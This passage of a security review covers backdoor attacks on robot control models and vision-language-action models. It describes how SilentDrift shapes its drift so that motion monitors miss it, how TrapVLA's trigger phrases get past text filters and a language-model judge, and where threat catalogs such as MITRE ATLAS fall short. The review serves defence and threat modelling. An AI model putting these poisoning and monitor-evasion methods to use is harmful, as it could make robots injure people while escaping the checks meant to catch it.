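If a trojan adds 1 millimeter to the left in each of 50 steps, the gripper ends up 5 centimeters to the left of the cup. A constant offset makes the arm's speed jump when it begins, which a monitor could notice. SilentDrift's offset grows gradually instead. At step t of T, the extra movement is α · S(t/T), where

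S(τ) = 6τ⁵ − 15τ⁴ + 10τ³

This curve rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. With α = 2 millimeters and T = 50, it gives the following movements.

| Step | Extra movement in this step | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 20 | 0.6 mm | 4 mm |
| 30 | 1.4 mm | 14 mm |
| 40 | 1.9 mm | 31 mm |
| 50 | 2.0 mm | 51 mm |

During the attack window, the extra movement changes by at most 0.08 millimeters per step. In the published algorithm, it peaks at 2 millimeters when the window closes, then drops to zero in a single step. A monitor might detect that drop.

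In *SilentDrift* (ACL Findings, July 2026), as in DropVLA, the attacker only supplies data. In one demonstration per task, the attacker adds a small red patch to the images while the hand approaches the object, and adds the drift to the recorded movements. The altered demonstrations make up 2% of the data in the experiments, although the abstract gives the rate as under 2%. At 1%, some tasks have no altered demonstration and the success rate drops sharply.

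On LIBERO, the attack had a success rate of 93.2% with VLA-Adapter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 92.7% with π0. Without the trigger, the trojaned VLA-Adapter completed 95.3% of its tasks, compared with 96.6% for a clean one, and the trojaned π0 completed 92.4%, compared with 93.2%. Attack success here is the relative drop in completed tasks, so it counts any failure. The trojaned VLA-Adapter still completed about 6.5% of its tasks with the trigger present.

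When the model predicted one step at a time, with a new camera image before each step, attack success fell to 56.1%. This supports the idea that missing camera feedback explains much of the attack's success, though not all of it. When the trigger appeared only 5 centimeters from the object, the arm usually reached the object before the drift had grown large enough for the attack to succeed.

SilentDrift gives weak evidence that its attack would go unnoticed. The paper lists it as the only VLA attack that evades both people reviewing the demonstrations and sensors monitoring the arm's motion, but reports no detection rate for either. Its evidence is video frames, a plotted path and a proof that the curve is smooth. A sudden, constant offset worked about as well in the tests, so the smoothness matters only for hiding the attack. The paper gives the drift's magnitude as 0.3 meters, although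 the drift begins only when the hand is within 0.15 meters of the object. If both are real distances, the robot would miss by far more than in the 5-centimeter example, and a person watching would probably see it.

All the tests took place in simulation. With a real robot, someone would have to watch it and make the patch appear as its hand approaches the object.

### TrapVLA: choosing how the robot fails

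Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, planted four different errors in one model. Each has its own trigger phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "From the robot's perspective,". The errors are ones that robots also make by themselves:

- **Early close.** The gripper closes before it reaches the object.
- **Grasp deviation.** The gripper closes at a chosen distance from the correct spot.
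- **Early open.** The gripper lets go before the object reaches its destination.
- **Release deviation.** The robot puts the object down at a chosen distance from its destination.

The trigger phrase is part of the instruction for the whole episode, but the robot should behave normally for most of it. In one example, the attacker changes only 23 actions. In all the other steps, the phrase accompanies normal movements, so the model may learn to ignore it.

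Liu and colleagues therefore train on pairs of examples that show the same moment of the same task, with and without the phrase. They add a term to the training objective that teaches the model the difference between the two movements:

L = average over altered steps of |Δa − Δâ| + average over other steps of max(|Δâ| − ε, 0)

Δa is the difference between the attacker's action and the normal one. Δâ is the difference between the model's own outputs with and without the phrase, and ε is a small tolerance. The first average trains the model to make the wrong movement, and the second keeps the phrase from changing anything else.

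Suppose the attacker wants the phrase to make the hand move 4 millimeters further left than normal in 20 of 200 steps, but the model ignores it. Ordinary training averages the error over all 200 steps, which gives 0.4 millimeters. The new term averages the error over only the 20 altered steps, which gives 4 millimeters, so the penalty for ignoring the phrase is ten times as large. The attacker has to control the training run to add this term, but DropVLA and SilentDrift don't require that control.

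An attack counts as a success if the gripper first closes or opens within 0.03 (presumably meters) of the attacker's chosen point, measured as the sum of the distances along the three axes. This measures how precisely the attacker controls the error, but not whether the task then fails.

The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. "Ordinary training" uses the same kind of poisoned data without the extra term. The clean models completed 97.1% (OpenVLA-OFT) and 97.5% (π0.5) of their normal tasks.

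| Model and attack | Normal tasks | Early close | Grasp deviation | Early open | Release deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, TrapVLA | 95% | 94% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary training | 92% | 6% | 82% | 1% | 84% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, DropVLA | 92% | 42% | 83% | 7% | 70% |
| π0.5, TrapVLA | 91% | 97% | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| π0.5, ordinary training | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 92% |
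| π0.5, DropVLA | 75% | 23% | 84% | 4% | 18% |

The extra term makes the two timing errors possible in OpenVLA-OFT but makes hardly any difference in π0.5, so an attacker targeting π0.5 may not need to control the training. Liu and colleagues think π0.5's separate action module can learn distinct movements for triggered and normal instructions.

DropVLA's low scores are consistent with Xu and colleagues' results because the tests differ. Xu and colleagues show the trigger at the moment when the gripper should open, while the test with the low scores requires the robot to open it at a particular place.

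Liu and colleagues also ran the trojaned π0.5 on a six-joint ROKAE arm. The two tasks were picking up an eggplant and picking up a cup, with 30 trials per condition. The robot made the chosen error in 235 of 240 triggered trials, and in at least 28 of 30 for every combination of task and error. Without a trigger phrase, it completed 28 of 30 eggplant trials and all 30 cup trials, compared with 29 and 30 for a clean model. A phrase is the same from every camera angle, which may partly explain why TrapVLA's triggers worked so much better on a real arm than DropVLA's blue cube, but the attacker has to get the phrase into the instruction.

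The phrases were hard to detect. ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less natural, removed part of the phrase in only 4 of 148 triggered instructions, yet it altered 29 of 37 clean ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that judged each instruction separately, labeled all of them clean. This is unsurprising because the phrases contain nothing malicious.

Replacing one word of a trigger phrase with a synonym, such as "viewpoint" for "perspective", lowered attack success by only 0.8 to 1.6 points on average. Liu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means the exact phrase isn't needed, so ordinary instructions might set off the trojan by accident. They didn't test how often this happens.

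### What ordinary safeguards would catch

Many robot arms have a force limit, a workspace the arm may not leave, and a monitor that stops the arm when it hits something or is about to. None of the three studies tested its attack against any of these safeguards, so the table is inferred from how the altered movements work.

| Altered movement | Force limit | Workspace limit | Collision monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
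| Gripper opens in mid-air (DropVLA, TrapVLA) | No, the force on the gripper falls | No, the arm stays on its normal path | No, the arm hits nothing |
| Gripper closes too early (TrapVLA) | No, if it closes on air | No | No |
| Hand misses by a few centimeters (SilentDrift, TrapVLA) | Only if the hand presses on something | Only near the boundary | Only if the hand hits something |
| Robot puts the object down in the wrong place (TrapVLA) | Only if the object presses on something | Only near the boundary | Only if something is in the way |

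These safeguards limit how the arm moves and how hard it pushes, but they don't check whether a movement makes sense for the task. Putting a cup down 5 centimeters off target is harmless in the middle of a table, but at the edge the same error makes the cup fall off without exceeding any limit.

The closest test is in DGBA, where a wheeled robot's speed limits, smoothing and collision avoidance only partly blocked the trojan. Smoothing may help even less against SilentDrift. Some robots average several overlapping predictions, which cancels random errors, but neighboring predictions contain almost the same drift, so averaging doesn't remove it. SilentDrift argues this mathematically but doesn't test it.

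Checks on specific actions look more promising. Xu and colleagues suggest that separate software should approve safety-critical actions, such as opening the gripper, and delay them if they don't fit the robot's state or the measured forces. For example, a wrist sensor could detect whether the shelf is already carrying the cup's weight. Such a check should stop a mid-air drop whatever the trigger, and the attacker in DropVLA can't tamper with external safety systems. But it would hinder a robot that has to drop things into a bin, and it would allow a release in the wrong place if there were a surface underneath.

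*SilentDrift* proposes countering drift by shortening the action chunks when the hand is near an object, so that the model sees new images sooner. The researchers expect this to be hard to tune, because a strict setting would interrupt normal movements and a loose one would miss the drift. Neither proposal has test results.

The detector from *TMT* caught most of the triggered DropVLA runs, but too late to prevent a drop. On unfamiliar tasks, it raised its first alarm an average of 5.7 model calls after the trigger appeared, compared with 49 for FIPER, the next best detector. If each call covers eight steps, as in DropVLA's training, the robot would have carried out about 45 steps before TMT's alarm. On familiar tasks, TMT's detector caught every run but still took 2.4 calls. Against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, it took only 0.3 calls, which could be early enough to stop a robot on its way to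 the wrong object. Even after a drop, the alarm can alert the owner to take the model out of service.

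## What threat catalogs say about trojaned policies

A security team protecting a robot usually starts with a threat catalog, a maintained list of attack techniques or risks, rather than with papers on LIBERO. It checks which entries apply to its own systems, and it may never test for an attack that the catalog leaves out. Governments also rely on these catalogs. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which lists cyber agencies from seven countries, refers readers to the MITRE ATLAS catalog and a NIST taxonomy of attacks.

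### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, catalogs ordinary cyberattacks in ATT&CK and attacks on AI systems in the newer ATLAS, which uses the same format. Each entry is a technique filed under one or more tactics, which are the attacker's aims at a given stage, such as getting access or avoiding detection. MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases in spring 2026 (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

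This table lists the entries closest to a trojaned policy in the July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026). "All" in the third column means predictive, generative and agentic AI.

| Entry | What the attacker does | Model types | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Changes the data, labels or feedback that a model learns from | All | Realized |
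| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Changes the weights, directly or through training | All | Demonstrated |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Tampers with hardware, data, software or models from a supplier | All | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Adds the trigger to the input of a poisoned model | Predictive only | Demonstrated |
| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Changes the scene that a model's sensors record | All | Demonstrated |
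| External Harms (AML.T0048) | Causes harm outside the attacked system | All | Realized |

The last column rates the evidence that a technique works. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible", the lowest rating, as shown by researchers in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" requires a test on a realistic system, and "realized" requires a real incident. A broad entry's rating gives little information about trojans. For example, ATLAS's data poisoning cases include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016 without planting a trigger.

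MITRE revised its text on data poisoning on July 31, 2026. The older wording, still on MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* page, already covers vulnerabilities that a trigger activates later, but it describes tampering only with the data or its labels. The new text adds attackers who "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". MITRE also revised Manipulate AI Model, the broader entry that contains Poison AI Model. That entry now describes models that otherwise work as expected but misbehave "only for selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions", which is close to a definition of a trojan.

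None of the entries in the table mentions reinforcement learning, robots or VLAs. The Poison AI Model entry lists the possible effects as "targeted categories in predictive AI models", targeted topics, concepts or facts in generative models, or generally worse performance. None of these describes a robot gripper that opens in response to a trigger. MITRE lists agentic AI among the model types for this entry but describes no effect specific to it.

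### The OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes short lists of the ten risks it considers most serious for a type of application. Three of them deal with AI:

- **Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025 edition).** Data and Model Poisoning includes backdoors that leave a language model's behavior unchanged until a trigger appears. Supply Chain covers downloaded models, datasets and the small add-on weights that people use for fine-tuning.
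- **Machine Learning Security Top 10 (2023 draft).** This list has separate entries for data poisoning, model poisoning and supply-chain attacks. Its examples of poisoning are mostly classifiers, such as a spam filter and a program that reads handwritten checks.
- **Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025).** The agents here are language models that use tools and keep memories. The closest entries are Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Rogue Agents, which concerns agents that depart from their intended purpose.

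NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, divides attacks into those on predictive AI and those on generative AI. Its section on backdoor poisoning covers attacks that add a pattern to some of the training data so that the model later responds to it. Most of the examples involve images, and the rest come from audio, text and security software. The 2025 edition also discusses agents, but these are language models connected to tools. A reinforcement-learning policy presumably belongs under predictive AI. A VLA is harder to place because it is built from a generative model but predicts movements.

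### Filing six attacks

The next table matches six attacks to the nearest catalog entries, based on the entries' definitions. "ML" and "LLM" mark entries from OWASP's machine-learning and language-model lists. The last column gives the part of each attack that no entry specifically describes.

| Attack | Nearest ATLAS entries | Nearest OWASP entries | No specific entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Training Data Poisoning, Poison AI Model | Data Poisoning (ML), Model Skewing (ML) | Altered rewards |
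| BAFFLE | Training Data Poisoning, Supply Chain: Data | Data Poisoning (ML), Supply Chain (LLM) | Altered rewards |
| Daze | Supply Chain: AI Software, Training Data Poisoning | AI Supply Chain Attacks (ML) | A simulator that ignores the agent's commands |
| BackdooRL | Poison AI Model, Supply Chain: Model | Model Poisoning (ML) | Another agent's moves as the trigger |
| BadVLA | Poison AI Model, Insert Backdoor Trigger | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM) | Physical harm |
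| SilentDrift | Training Data Poisoning, Insert Backdoor Trigger | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM) | Physical harm that builds up over several steps |

BAFFLE fits the catalogs best because its attacker publishes a poisoned dataset, a route that both MITRE and OWASP describe. The altered rewards fit less well. A reward is a form of feedback, so MITRE's July wording arguably covers it, though that wording was probably written for chatbots, which learn from people's ratings of their answers. OWASP's closest match is Model Skewing, whose example is a loan applicant who feeds false repayment records into a bank's model. Someone who trains robots could read either entry without thinking of the reward function. Neither entry mentions clipping rewards to their natural range, a defense that defeats some of these attacks.

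The simulator in Daze is software from a supplier, so it belongs under ATLAS's AI Software entry. The entry includes a tactic that would suit the attacker, the "rug pull", in which a publisher releases a harmless package, waits until enough people use it, and then releases a malicious version. Users would therefore have to inspect every update to a simulator as well as the first version. However, the incidents behind this entry mostly involve code that steals data or runs commands on the victim's computer. Daze only changes which simulated movement follows a command, which malware scanners are not designed to detect.

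BackdooRL's trigger is harder to classify. In MITRE's trigger entry, an attacker may "add a perceptual trigger into inference data", but BackdooRL's opponent activates the trojan by standing still, which the rules of the game allow, and adds nothing to the data. Physical Environment Access is closer, since it covers anyone who can influence a model through the place where its data is collected. That would include the driver in *Stop-and-Go* who activates a trojan in a traffic controller by braking.

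ATLAS divides External Harms into financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of intellectual property. A knife dropped on someone's foot would count as user harm, but the only examples in MITRE's definition of user harm are financial and reputational damage. The part of MITRE's ATT&CK that covers industrial control systems has suitable entries, Damage to Property and Loss of Safety, which a team using only ATLAS would miss.

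Harm that builds up is even harder to classify. The ATLAS technique Erode AI Model Integrity covers attackers who gradually lower a system's performance until its owner loses confidence in it. The technique fits a robot that drops slightly more cups than it should, although MITRE assumes the attacker uses adversarial inputs. It doesn't fit SilentDrift, whose error grows within a single movement.

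MITRE marks the trigger entry as relevant only to predictive AI. A team that classifies its VLA as generative or agentic AI and filters entries by AI type would see the technique for planting a trojan but miss the one for activating it.

### No known incident

Catalogs grow partly from incidents, and there seems to be no publicly known case of an attacker activating a trojan in a deployed robot's policy. Similarly, MITRE's ATLAS, which covers AI in general, rates Poison AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger as demonstrated, not realized. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a review by the security company Recorded Future, describes how researchers took over commercial robots through wireless connections, cloud services, voice commands and text placed in a camera's view. None of these attacks altered a model's weights.

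An attacker has little reason to plant a trojan while easier methods work. Several Unitree robots had a flaw in their Bluetooth and Wi-Fi setup that gave anyone within radio range full control, and a hijacked robot could spread the attack to others nearby. By comparison, the attacker in *SilentDrift* has to get altered demonstrations into the owner's training data and then make a red patch appear as the robot's hand approaches an object.

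But the lack of incidents can't be the whole explanation, because ATLAS accepts techniques that researchers have shown only in a laboratory, and MITRE has published case studies of such work. In October 2021, MITRE ATLAS (2021) added one about a backdoor attack on the deep-learning models inside mobile apps, based on research that found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play. TrapVLA's tests on a real robot arm are similar evidence.

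Case studies are also rare. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one, counted 31 accepted between 2020 and mid-2025. With so few, a missing robot attack probably reflects who submitted cases more than how dangerous MITRE considers the attack.

### The other kind of backdoor: Unitree's Go1

One robot incident does appear under the word "backdoor". In 2025, researchers found an undocumented service in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, that gave remote access through a tunneling service called CloudSail. According to Recorded Future, an exposed web interface could let an attacker locate these robots worldwide and, without a password, watch the camera feed of any that were online. If the owner had not changed the default login, the attacker could take full control. Recorded Future leaves open whether this was a backdoor or a design failure.

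This flaw is in a software service, not in what the robot's neural networks learned. An attacker exploits it by connecting to the robot and giving it commands, so taking the robot offline stops the attack, a network monitor may notice the connection, and a software update can remove the service. A trojan in a policy can activate without a connection. For example, the robot could misbehave when its camera sees a mug, even if it has never been online. Updating the operating software would leave the trojan in place unless the update also replaced the policy's weights.

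An attacker who controlled a robot through a remote-access flaw could replace its policy with a trojaned copy, which would remain after the owner fixed the flaw. The owner could detect the swap by comparing the policy file's hash with the original's.

Most of Recorded Future's advice deals with remote access. It recommends separating robots from other networks, watching for data sent abroad, tracking published vulnerabilities and checking that manufacturers don't build fixed keys into their products. These measures would not reveal a trojan. Recorded Future also recommends preparing to remove a whole fleet at short notice, which would help against both remote access and trojans, since every robot with the same trojaned weights responds to the same trigger. It expects companies to start selling products that monitor how a robot's motors behave. Such a product could detect a triggered movement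 that looks abnormal, but it could miss a gripper opening at the wrong moment, because the movement itself is normal.

### Growth aimed at agents that use software

Another explanation for the thin coverage is that the catalogs' maintainers have been busy with language-model agents. The September 2025 update of ATLAS added techniques for agentic AI that MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that secures such agents. Cunningham and Dotter describe a joint project that focused heavily on agents and language models and contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, ten mitigations and 20 case studies. The whole catalog had 112 techniques and sub-techniques that month.

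Cunningham and Dotter describe agentic systems as ones that decide and act by themselves, in different environments and with less human oversight. A robot with a VLA would fit this description, but the entries that apply only to agentic AI are about software. In MITRE ATLAS, they cover poisoned tools, an agent's configuration files, hidden instructions that activate after a user's action, and agents that waste money on calls to paid services. The project's first exercises for defenders simulated attacks on company chatbots, and Sundar (2026) introduced an ATLAS investigation of OpenClaw, an agent that operates software for its user.

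The choice of contributors may have reinforced this, since members of such a project tend to bring the threats they face. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations, including five banks, several security companies, a hospital operator and Microsoft. Siemens, which makes industrial control equipment, is the closest to robotics.

The catalogs' focus on software agents is reasonable, since attackers already exploit these agents. ATLAS cites a poisoned tool that secretly copied its users' private data. But a security team looking under "agents" will find a lot of guidance on email assistants and very little on robots.

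MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques for the catalog's Enterprise part, which covers office networks and cloud services. The part on industrial control systems gained techniques for running code and for controlling compromised equipment remotely.

### Separate standards for robots

Robots have safety and security standards of their own, written mostly by engineers who work on machinery and control systems. They approach the problem from a different side:

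- **ISO 10218** sets safety requirements for industrial robots, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force near people. Its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.
- **IEC 62443** covers the security of industrial control systems. It deals with access rights, the separation of networks, secure software development and updates.
- **MITRE EMB3D**, released in 2024, lists threats to embedded devices, the small computers inside machines. MITRE groups them by the device's hardware, system software, application software and network connections.

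Suppose a factory buys a robot arm with a BadVLA-style policy. The arm starts only software that the manufacturer signed, accepts commands only from authorized users, sits on a separate network and has a working emergency stop. The arm could pass checks of all these protections, because the manufacturer signed the trojaned weights along with the rest of the software.

The standards still help. The protections that ISO 10218 requires don't depend on the policy, so they limit how fast a triggered arm can move and how hard it can push, though they wouldn't stop it from dropping what it holds. Under IEC 62443, manufacturers are also expected to manage the security risks of components from other suppliers. A manufacturer that thought to include downloaded weights and demonstration data could cover them as easily as a software library.

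The split leaves nobody clearly responsible. A robotics engineer may regard the policy as the AI team's problem, while an AI security team may never see the standards for the machine the policy controls.

### Combining the catalogs for one robot

In a 2026 study of a ground robot with a language-model planner, Nagaraja and colleagues found that no single threat catalog adequately covered the robot. They tried to combine three, using ATT&CK for attacks on networks and computers, ATLAS for attacks on the robot's perception and OWASP's language-model list for attacks through instructions.

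The analysis uses STRIDE, a method that covers six types of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, denying an action afterwards, disclosing information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. It includes a diagram of how data moves through the system, with one trust boundary around the server that plans the robot's work and another around the robot. It then applies STRIDE at six points where data crosses a boundary, such as the wireless link between the server and the robot.

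Threats from different catalogs often applied to the same part of a system. On the wireless link, an attacker could intercept commands (an ATT&CK technique) or distort the sensor readings the robot sends back (an ATLAS technique). Text captured by the robot's camera could also pass over the link and influence the planner. A team that assigned each catalog to a different specialist could miss how one attack leads to another. Nagaraja and colleagues traced three such chains of attacks from an outside entry point to an unsafe movement.

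They left out data poisoning and tampered models because their planner runs on another company's servers, where the robot's owner can't see or change the weights. This excludes the part of ATLAS most relevant to trojans. Their examples from ATLAS are Craft Adversarial Data and External Harms, and their examples from OWASP are prompt injection, unsafe handling of a model's output and giving a model too much freedom to act.

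Their approach would still help against a trojaned planner, because they treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor" and never assume that its output is safe. An independent check between the planner and the motors would apply whether the planner had received a malicious instruction or had a trojan. Xie and Wei-Kocsis's second model, which compares each command with the user's request, is such a check.

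That protection is harder to apply to a VLA. The planner in this study produces a written plan that crosses a boundary, where it can be inspected before the robot moves. A VLA turns the image directly into joint or hand movements, often inside the robot. Its owner also usually downloads and fine-tunes the weights, which brings back the supply-chain threats that Nagaraja and colleagues could leave aside.

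### Whether the general entries are enough

One could reasonably argue that the catalogs have no gap, because they are supposed to describe attacks at a general level. ATLAS has an entry for poisoned data that covers both spam filters and robots, just as ATT&CK has one for stolen passwords that covers both banks and hospitals. If MITRE wrote separate versions of the six entries above for classifiers, language models, reinforcement-learning agents and VLAs, there would be 24 nearly identical entries. Each new model design would add six more, making the catalog harder to search.

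The general entries also lead to useful defenses. A robot owner guarding against Supply Chain Compromise will record where the weights came from, compare files with published hashes, limit who can change the training data and test the model before use. These measures are the same for a VLA as for an image classifier. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) covers what is specific to AI in its guidance on AI supply chains, but adds that ordinary supply-chain risk management still applies. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* maps backdoored open models onto existing ATLAS techniques and argues that organizations should treat models as software.

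MITRE's July revision strengthens this argument. Its phrase "selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions" covers triggers such as a red mug, an opponent who stands still and an unusual starting pose. "Data-collection processes" could cover a malicious simulator. On this reading, a robotics team only has to apply the general wording to its own equipment, as every catalog user must.

This argument is convincing for the list of techniques. A careful reader would recognize at least one entry for each of the six attacks, and the only clear omission is physical harm, which ATT&CK already offers a way to add. The argument is weaker for the defenses, because general advice on testing doesn't transfer as easily. A tester can show a classifier thousands of labeled images in a minute, but has to run a robot through whole tasks, and a trojan like BackdooRL's activates only if another agent makes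 the right moves. Some defenses also make sense only for agents, such as checking whether a simulator carries out the commands it receives, or requiring software to approve the opening of a gripper.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defenses, links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects an attack touches, such as a file or a network connection. MITRE has not defined these objects for D3FEND's *Insert Backdoor Trigger* and *Poison AI Model*, or for data poisoning, and invites readers to contribute them. D3FEND therefore suggests no countermeasures for these attacks, whatever type of model they target.

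Small additions to MITRE ATLAS would probably help more than a separate catalog for robots. MITRE could add physical harm to External Harms, extend the trigger entry to agentic AI, and name rewards and simulators as examples of poisoned feedback. A case study of a trojan on a real robot arm would give defenders a worked example. ATLAS accepts outside submissions, and robotics researchers are better placed to write this case study than the banks and security companies that have supplied much of the recent material.
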